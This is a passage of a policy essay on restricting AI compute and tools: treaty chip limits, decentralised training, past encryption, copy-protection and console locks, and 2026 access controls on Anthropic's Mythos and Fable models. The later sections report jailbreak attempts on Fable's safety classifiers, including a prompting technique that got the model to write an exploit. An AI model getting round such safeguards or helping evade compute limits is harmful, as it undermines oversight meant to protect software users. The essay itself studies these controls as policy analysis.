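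Actual models show a similar trend. According to Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on an index that combines many tests of ability. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a quarter as much, and scores 148. Better algorithms may not explain all of the gain, because developers can also train a model on a larger model's answers, and the total doesn't include the computation used to train the larger model.

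Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much computation as the treaty allows. A developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about 19 months later at the slower rate of progress, or five months later at the faster rate. Adapting an existing model takes even less computation, typically under 1% of the amount used to train it, according to an estimate Ansari cites. For Kimi K2.5, that would be at most 105 days' work for the 16 chips.

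Nobody knows how much computation a catastrophically dangerous model would take today, and how soon home computers could make the limits useless depends on that amount. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, every date in the table would be a little over six years later at the slower rate, but only about 20 months later at the faster one.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow under the draft treaty, because researchers test new methods by training models and the treaty would ban much of that research. But any progress that still occurred would be very hard to undo. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

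### Linking computers over the internet

The sixteen-chip limit also depends on inspectors noticing when small groups combine their chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) asks policymakers to distinguish between distributed training, which uses several data centres owned by one company, and decentralised training, which pools computers belonging to many people. Large companies have already trained frontier models across their own data centres. Start-ups trying decentralised training had raised around $145 million by mid-2025 and hoped to match o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of that year.

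The main obstacle to training a model over the internet is the speed of ordinary connections. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step. At typical home upload speeds, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Developers get round this by communicating less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such training run up to that time, which produced a language model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant kept a full copy of the model and repeated the same cycle:

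1. Train the copy alone for 30 steps, then calculate how much each weight has changed.
2. Divide the changes into blocks of 4,096, and send only the 64 largest from each block. Save most of what is left over and add it to the next round.
3. Download the contributions that a central program, the validator, has selected after testing whether they improve the model. Average them and update the copy.

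Each change that a participant sends takes 14 bits, 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Since participants send their changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of roughly 4,400.

The run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what MIRI's treaty would ban. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in many subjects, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored lower than Llama 2 on several other tests, but had trained on little more than half as much text. The run shows that training over the internet works, although this model was only about as good as one from three years earlier.

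Anyone could join without permission, but each participant was supposed to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. These are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a single participant would exceed the treaty's limit. The run also relied on the validator and on Cloudflare, a commercial storage company, and a government could try to shut down either. Ansari reports a concern that future networks might have no central point to switch off, but the network Lidin and colleagues built is not like that.

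In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest frontier models. The computation used for such training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates the gap would close in about five years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, too little for a frontier model even in 2025. Training also becomes less efficient when it is split among separate groups of chips. Using eight groups instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power, and 10,000 groups might need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

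The comparison with the frontier is less reassuring if a treaty sets a low ceiling on training compute. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. Even if it wasted five-sixths of its work, it would take about a month to match a model trained in a data centre with 10²⁴ FLOP. However, most volunteers' computers have too little memory for the method used to train Covenant-72B. Developers would have to split the model itself across these computers, which start-ups have so far done only with much smaller models.

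*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that slow connections and small memories make phones and computers far less useful than their raw speed suggests. Plan A's estimate that one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers partly allows for this. That estimate is for a current frontier model. If the computation needed for that level of ability fell threefold a year, about 1% of the world's devices would be enough after two years. That is still tens of millions of machines, which would be hard to assemble in secret.

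According to Ansari, the most sceptical view in the literature is that computing for AI is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all networked computers. The evidence so far is against this, because the largest models are still trained in large data centres. Ansari warns that if training over the internet keeps scaling up, frontier training could become much harder to detect within a decade.

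### Running a finished model at home

These limits on training don't affect the use of models that already exist. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could go undeclared under MIRI's treaty, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could run one of these models.

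A gaming card can run only smaller models, but these improve quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best model that fits on one top gaming card matches the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53 on a general index of AI ability. OpenAI's leading model in December 2024, o1, had scored 52.

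The real delay is probably longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI's figures for gaming cards also stop in August 2025. Its more recent figure, an average lag of four months since January 2026, covers open-weight models of any size, and the best of those are far too large for one card. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a leading open model, in about 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the frontier, the card would be nearly two years behind. This is one speaker's forecast, but it suggests that 6 to 12 months may be an underestimate.

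The delay gives governments some time to see what a frontier model can do before people can run an equally capable one at home, but it does not let governments prevent that. If the weights of a dangerous model spread and it fitted on a gaming card, a limit on the number of chips would be useless. The only technical way to keep the model off home computers would be to make them run nothing but approved programs and weights.

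## What happened when governments and companies restricted computing before?

Games consoles have blocked unapproved programs since the 1980s, and in 2002 a US senator tried to require copy-protection locks in nearly every digital device. Governments have also restricted encryption and hacking tools, and courts have ordered particular people to stay away from computers. None of these restrictions concerned AI, but most ran into the same problem: a computer will run whatever program its owner manages to load.

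### Encryption

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Nobody could export it without a licence from the State Department, and publishing it online counted as exporting it. Companies could get permission fairly easily for products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

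Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. People soon posted it on the internet, and it spread abroad. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995. In 1997, European volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages of a newer version's code and turned them back into working software.

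The Clinton administration also tried to influence the encryption that Americans used within the United States. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a voluntary device that would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of it, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while denying the police the information they needed to find the key. By then few people outside the government wanted a Clipper phone, and the administration soon gave up on the chip.

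The export controls ended more gradually. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export most encryption products with keys of any length after one technical review, and letting people post source code online if they notified officials.

The export controls never kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but they did delay its arrival in ordinary products, because many companies sold a weak version abroad or left encryption out altogether. That delay was very useful to intelligence agencies. It also left ordinary users less secure, some of them much later. In 2015 researchers found that more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick several common browsers into using them.

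### Is source code speech?

In 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. A federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, in May 1999. The majority held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expression under the First Amendment because cryptographers used it to state their ideas exactly and check each other's work.

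The opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited as the case that made source code protected speech, was law for less than five months. The court withdrew it to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its export rules. In 2000 a second appeals court went further in *Junger v. Daley*, treating all source code as protected and comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, since a government may restrict even protected speech if its reasons are good enough. In 2001 a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

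The newest ruling protects code more narrowly still. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in the state, and the company sued. Writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment protects code only when the use a law restricts communicates ideas, not when it merely performs a function. Krause noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even to teach others how. A musical score differs from a program because writing the score cannot by itself make a machine do anything.

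The court dismissed the case because the company had not explained how anyone used its files to express anything. It did not find that gun files are purely functional. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered "without more". According to the docket for *No. 26-184* (2026), New Jersey at first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response. The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

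If the ruling stands, American law would probably protect a compiler's source code from an AI rule better than it would protect model weights. Programmers read and argue about source code, but nobody can read a file of weights, so the weights would likely be harder to defend as an exchange of ideas.

### Copy protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, forbids people to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make or distribute tools to do so. Anyone who wilfully violates it for profit can get up to five years in prison for a first offence. The law does not generally require devices to have locks, so companies decide what to lock.

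Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In 1999 a program that removed the encryption, which a Norwegian teenager named Jon Lech Johansen had helped create, appeared online. The studios won their American case against a magazine publisher who had posted the program, but Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice, and people printed the code on T-shirts. Software for copying DVDs has been easy to find ever since.

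The law caused more trouble for researchers than for people copying films at home. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper about weaknesses in a music-protection scheme after the record industry threatened legal action, and presented it only months later. That July the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to a conference in Las Vegas to talk about the locks on electronic books. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer. Companies also tried to use the law for purposes that had little to do with copying. The printer maker Lexmark used it against a firm whose chips let Lexmark printers accept other companies' toner cartridges, until an appeals court ruled against Lexmark in 2004.

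Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on breaking digital locks. In July 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption for people who wanted to examine or repair the software in their cars, partly because it feared that owners would alter their engines and pollute more. Two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of building cars with software that made them pollute more. The Librarian granted the exemption in October, but an exemption only lets a person break the lock and does not let anyone else sell them the tool to do it.

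Section 1201 is still in force. Music companies have largely stopped locking the songs they sell as downloads, and Apple removed the locks from its whole music catalogue in 2009. Streaming services still lock films, but illegal copies circulate anyway. It is hard to say how much copying the law has prevented, because streaming made it easier to pay for music and films over the same period.

A bill that Senator Fritz Hollings introduced in March 2002 would have given manufacturers and copyright owners a year to agree on a copy-protection standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have set one. It would then have been illegal to sell a digital media device without the approved protection. The bill defined these devices as any hardware or software that reproduces, displays or retrieves copyrighted works in digital form, which covers practically every computer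 and many programs. Technology companies and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee opposed the bill, and it died without a vote. The FCC then tried a narrower rule. It ordered makers of digital television receivers to obey a "broadcast flag" that limited copying. A court struck the order down in 2005, before it took effect, because Congress had never given the commission that power.

In 2009 China ordered manufacturers to supply a filtering program, Green Dam, with all new computers from 1 July. Researchers at the University of Michigan found flaws that would have let any website a user visited take over a computer running the program. After protests from manufacturers, foreign governments and Chinese internet users, the government postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, and later said that home users need not install the program.

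### Hacking tools

Security testers break into networks with the same programs that criminals use, so a law against hacking tools has to tell the two groups apart by purpose. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes people who prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Some German researchers took their tools offline or moved their websites abroad. A computer magazine tested the law by reporting the government's information-security office to prosecutors for distributing a password-cracking program, and they declined to act.

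In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected complaints from people who worked with such tools, ruling that the law did not apply to them. It read the law as covering only programs written or altered with the intent to commit crimes. Testers could therefore still legally use programs that were useful to both attackers and defenders. The law remains in force, but criminals can download the same programs from other countries, and much of its early effect was to frighten people who were not breaking it.

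Western companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In response, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls in December 2013 on systems for building, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. When the United States published a draft rule to implement them in 2015, security companies objected that an engineer might need a licence to tell a colleague in another country about a flaw. That year, legal uncertainty led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers reported flaws in phones to the manufacturers.

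The United States abandoned its draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the member countries agreed to exempt people reporting vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. The American version took effect in March 2022 with a further exemption for most ordinary security work. So defenders waited about four years for an exemption that the drafters could have written at the start. Meanwhile, spyware companies obtained licences. Italy gave one of them, Hacking Team, permission to sell to dozens of countries and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers.

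### People barred from computers

Courts have sometimes restricted the person instead of the machine. When Kevin Mitnick, the best-known American hacker of the 1990s, left prison in January 2000, a court order barred him from using computers or mobile phones for three years without his probation officer's permission. He got permission to write a book on a laptop as long as he stayed offline. The order expired in 2003, and he made a career as a security consultant.

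Such orders have become harder to justify because people now need a computer to find work or deal with a bank. American appeals courts began striking down broad bans in the early 2000s. In 2011 the English Court of Appeal ruled out blanket bans on using the internet, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Judges now more often ban particular uses or order people to accept monitoring software.

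Even prisons, which can control nearly everything their inmates own, sometimes fail to keep unauthorized computers out. At the Marion Correctional Institution in Ohio, prisoners took old computers apart for recycling. Some kept enough parts to build two working machines, moved them about 1,100 feet through the prison and past a checkpoint, and hid them above the ceiling of a training room. They connected the machines to the prison's network and used them to look up inmates' records, create passes to restricted areas and apply for credit cards in another prisoner's name.

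In July 2015, monitoring software at the Marion prison detected heavy internet use under a contractor's login on a day the contractor was not at work, and staff followed the cables to computers hidden in the ceiling. The state's inspector general reported the case in 2017 and blamed lax supervision. The restriction failed at Marion, but most prisoners do not have a secret computer. Marion's prisoners also had a supply of spare parts, and staff found the machines because the machines had to use a monitored network.

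### Consoles, phones and app stores

Nintendo put a lockout chip in the console it launched in the United States in 1985 so that only approved cartridges would work. Modern consoles use code signing for the same purpose. Most of these locks have failed at some point. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, and the US Air Force linked about 1,700 of the consoles into a supercomputer. Sony withdrew the feature in April 2010. That December, researchers showed that Sony had made a mathematical mistake in producing its signatures, which let outsiders work out the private key. Sony sued one of the people who published their results, and later settled with customers over the loss of Linux.

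Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from 2013, resisted hacking for about a decade. Its designers aimed only to make breaking it cost more than about ten games, so that pirates would have little to gain. From 2016 Microsoft also let anyone who paid about $20 run their own programs on the console in a special mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to break its protections. Nintendo has relied more on the courts. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who helped to sell devices for running pirated games on its consoles, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in the United States in 2022.

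Apple has locked the iPhone against unapproved software since 2007. Hobbyists broke the lock within weeks and kept breaking it for years, and a DMCA exemption made this legal in the United States in 2010. Breaking the lock later became much harder. Apple can repair a flaw on most of the world's iPhones within weeks, and since 2025 it has offered up to $2 million to researchers who report the most serious attacks. Companies that sell spyware to governments still find ways in, so the lock now stops the phone's owner more reliably than it stops a rich attacker.

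Apple's control also means that governments can pressure it to remove apps. In 2017 the company removed apps that help people evade internet censorship from its Chinese store, and in 2025, at the US Justice Department's request, it removed an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Competition law has weakened Apple's control a little. Since March 2024 Apple has had to let people in the European Union install apps from other companies' stores, although it still checks and signs each app.

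Android phones have always allowed *sideloading*, which means installing apps from outside Google's store, but Google is now making it harder. Since 30 September 2026, certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have accepted apps from participating stores only if the developers have verified their identities with Google (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rules go worldwide in January 2027 (Simons 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*) and will eventually apply wherever an app comes from (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Google justifies them with its finding that apps sideloaded from the internet carry malware over 50 times as often as apps in its own store.

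Owners can still install an unverified app by going through extra steps and then waiting 24 hours, as Simons also describes, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the change when it calls it a block on every unregistered app "with no opt-out". The wait makes it harder for a phone scammer to rush someone into installing something. Still, developers who want to spare their users these steps have to give Google government identification and accept its terms, and F-Droid, a store for free software, calls the change an "existential threat". Android will still be more open than the iPhone, because Google checks who wrote an app but doesn't have to approve what the app does. Google would need little new technology to remove this option and block unverified apps completely.

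These locks have lasted mainly because the maker designs the hardware and can keep updating the software, but also because customers have had little reason to break them. The approved list includes nearly everything most owners want, and anyone who wants to write programs can buy a PC. If a law locked the PC as well, many more people with the skill to break the lock would have a reason to try.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

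The closest thing to the Hollings bill today is the regulation of 3D printers. American police traced about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), though nobody knows how many were printed. Most states that have acted forbid people to make such guns or distribute the files. New York became the first to regulate the printers themselves, with a law signed in May 2026.

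*N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as published by Public.Law, would require 3D printers to check every design before printing and refuse any that an algorithm identified as a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut shapes out of solid material. Experts have a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not feasible, the requirement does not take effect until they decide that it is. Officials may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop detectors. Sellers who break the law would face a penalty of $5,000 per product, according to Stateline's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*.

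California's 3D printer bill was originally much stricter. The June version would have banned the sale of any printer missing from an official list of models with blocking technology (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). The version that became law on 26 September depends on whether ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for that technology. The state must start checking for one by July 2027 (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). If ASTM has published a standard, the state gets two years to issue guidance or regulations. If there is still no standard in July 2029, officials can stop checking. Stevenson thinks ASTM is very unlikely to write one, which would leave the law "effectively neutered" (*California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, 2026).

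So no printer in either state has to block anything yet. A similar bill in Washington state died in March (BillTrack50, *WA HB2321*, 2026). The idea may still spread, since the gun-control group Everytown is asking Colorado to adopt it next year (Everytown, *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 Into Law*). EFF calls the New York rule surveillance and censorship, and Mir's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) warns other states against copying it before anyone has seen it work.

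People in the industry disagree about whether blocking can work. A manager at Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told ABC News that the method is mature and ready to use. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation but says "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them somewhere else, and a stricter detector will reject more harmless objects. Many hobby printers also run open-source software that the owner can replace, so a government serious about blocking would have to lock down the printers themselves.

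Some machines already detect and block forbidden jobs. Colour photocopiers have blocked the copying of many banknotes since the 1990s, and the image editor Photoshop has done so since 2004, though few users have noticed. But central banks design the notes and can add a pattern for machines to detect, whereas people who design illegal guns or develop forbidden AI models would have no reason to make detection easier.

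### How the cases compare

| Restriction | Enforcement | Who got round it | Who was harmed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Licences and criminal investigations | Publishers, foreign firms, anyone who downloaded PGP | Users of weak products; researchers | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Clipper chip | Voluntary sales; government held the keys | A researcher, though few people needed to | Few people | Abandoned in the 1990s |
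| DMCA section 1201 | Lawsuits and prosecutions | People who copy films | Researchers, repairers, rival manufacturers | In force, with exemptions |
| Hollings bill | Ban on selling unprotected devices | Nobody, as it never passed | Nobody | Died in 2002 |
| German section 202c | Prosecution | Criminals using foreign sources | Security researchers | In force, read narrowly |
| Wassenaar intrusion controls | Export licences | Spyware companies mostly got licences | Defenders, until the exemptions | In force, with exemptions |
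| Computer bans on individuals | Probation officers and prison staff | Some prisoners | People who needed computers for work | Narrower court orders; prisons still restrict use |
| Consoles and iPhones | Code signing, updates, lawsuits | Hobbyists, pirates, spyware companies | Owners and developers of rejected apps | Largely holding |
| Android verification | Identity checks and delays | Owners may use the slow route | Developers who will not register | Four countries; worldwide in January |
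| Gun-blocking printers | Ban on selling printers without a detector | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | New York and California laws await standards |

The table probably makes restrictions look worse than they are, because failed restrictions lead to court cases and famous defendants, while successful ones, like the banknote check, go unnoticed for decades. Some of the failed restrictions also partly worked. Encryption controls slowed the spread of strong encryption products for most of a decade, and a government worried about AI might welcome a delay that long.

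On the other hand, the successful locks only had to work most of the time. Nintendo can stay profitable if a small share of its customers run pirated games. A government trying to keep a catastrophic program away from everyone would fail if the same share of people evaded its restrictions, so the long life of console locks is weaker evidence that such restrictions would work.

The larger difficulty is that most of these cases concern software or information, which can be copied and downloaded, while AI chips are physical goods. The Cold War controls on exporting fast computers are a closer parallel to limits on AI chips, and they did keep the most powerful machines out of many foreign laboratories. But they defined a fast computer by a fixed performance threshold, and ordinary products kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer with pictures of tanks, boasting that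 the government classed it as a weapon. From 1998 American companies had to notify the government before selling countries such as China and India a computer that exceeded 2 billion theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion.

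## Can access to AI coding tools be restricted?

Most coding agents rely on a model that runs on an AI company's servers. A small program on the user's computer sends instructions and code to the model, which returns changes to make and commands to run. The company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, and the program then does nothing. A debugger, by contrast, is stored on its owner's computer, and nobody can remove it without access to that computer.

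Coding agents are also the programming tools a government would most want to restrict. They let people program in ordinary language, and the best ones do work that used to take a team of engineers. After testing Claude Fable 5 before its release, the payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model had taken a day to make one change throughout a 50-million-line program, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. An agent that can work through a program of that size can also find its flaws. In 2026, both Anthropic and the US government restricted who could use such an agent.

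### Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

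Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an outside developer, approved of the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

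Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5 and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests, so that a request that narrowly evaded them would still be far from dangerous. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

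Testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that would get round the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. They did not find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the launch that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

### The export controls of June 2026

On a Friday afternoon, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting anyone outside the United States, or any foreigner inside it, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

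An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 12 June 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. An executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly avoided licensing. The Commerce Department used its existing export powers to impose a licence anyway.

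Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the other company as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If so, foreigners could get the same dangerous capabilities elsewhere despite the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no technical details that would contradict it.

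In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to officials recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

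The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research.

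OpenAI went through something similar without a formal order. Under pressure from the administration, it released GPT-5.6 in late June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not that officials would approve each customer. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the limits after the Commerce Department tested the model.

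So a government can restrict a coding agent on a company's servers within hours, without searching anyone's computer. It could not do that to PGP in the 1990s, because people already had the program on their own machines. But the June order was far too broad, shutting out all users for more than two weeks when officials wanted to exclude only foreigners.

### Who can use the strongest models now

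Anthropic still sells one model under two names: Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations. The split makes little difference to ordinary work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI use their schemes to decide who may use a model for security work that its safeguards would otherwise block, but neither asks customers for a licence to program.

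| Access | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
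| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced security tests; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* to three tiers in October 2026. It asks individuals for a passport or similar document and possibly a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access from anyone it sees breaking its policies.

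OpenAI's Daybreak scheme grew out of an earlier one, Trusted Access for Cyber, which based access on customers' identity and trustworthiness. Individuals cannot currently apply for Daybreak Red, though a few have it as an exception. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, so an independent researcher with only Blue access gets fewer refusals only on older models. OpenAI also forbids customers to pass Daybreak access on to their own clients.

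These rules suit established companies. A self-taught tester who works alone can get the lower tier of either scheme but, however skilled, can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. The West Virginia engineers who caught Volkswagen would have qualified easily as a university team, but would have had to explain in advance what they were looking for.

Vetting also tends to follow nationality. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but when the June order came, Anthropic told it that it would get no access. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which users kept it. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access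 to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Mythos 5.1 existed, and neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute had it, according to Techzine. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest model.

Some companies block their own staff from AI models based on location. According to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off employees in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of the developer's terms of use.

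Publicly available models soon catch up with restricted ones. Mythos 5.1, which was reserved for vetted organisations, scored 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scores 81.3% when Anthropic switches its safeguards off. Only the classifiers on Opus 5.5 keep the public from using this skill for attacks.

### What the restrictions did for defenders

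Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but by the time Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations, the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to verifying them, reporting them to the right people and repairing them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A head start of a few months helps Microsoft, which has staff to write repairs, much more than it helps the volunteers who maintain many free programs. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing such programs.

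The suspension in June interrupted this work. More than a hundred technology executives wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and split up security teams, which often include foreigners. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email-security company, thought access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but said the time might come when models could do much more serious harm. These reactions came within four days of the order and do not include a count of flaws that stayed open longer because of it. There is also no figure for attacks that the restrictions prevented.

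Anthropic has since tried a service in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot give the model any other instructions. Other companies are building Mythos into security products that work the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from letting people steer the model directly. The service helps a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it is less useful to an independent researcher with an unusual idea about where the flaws might be. Anyone who steals a company's code might also still learn from the list how to attack it.

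### Breaking RSA records on idle machines

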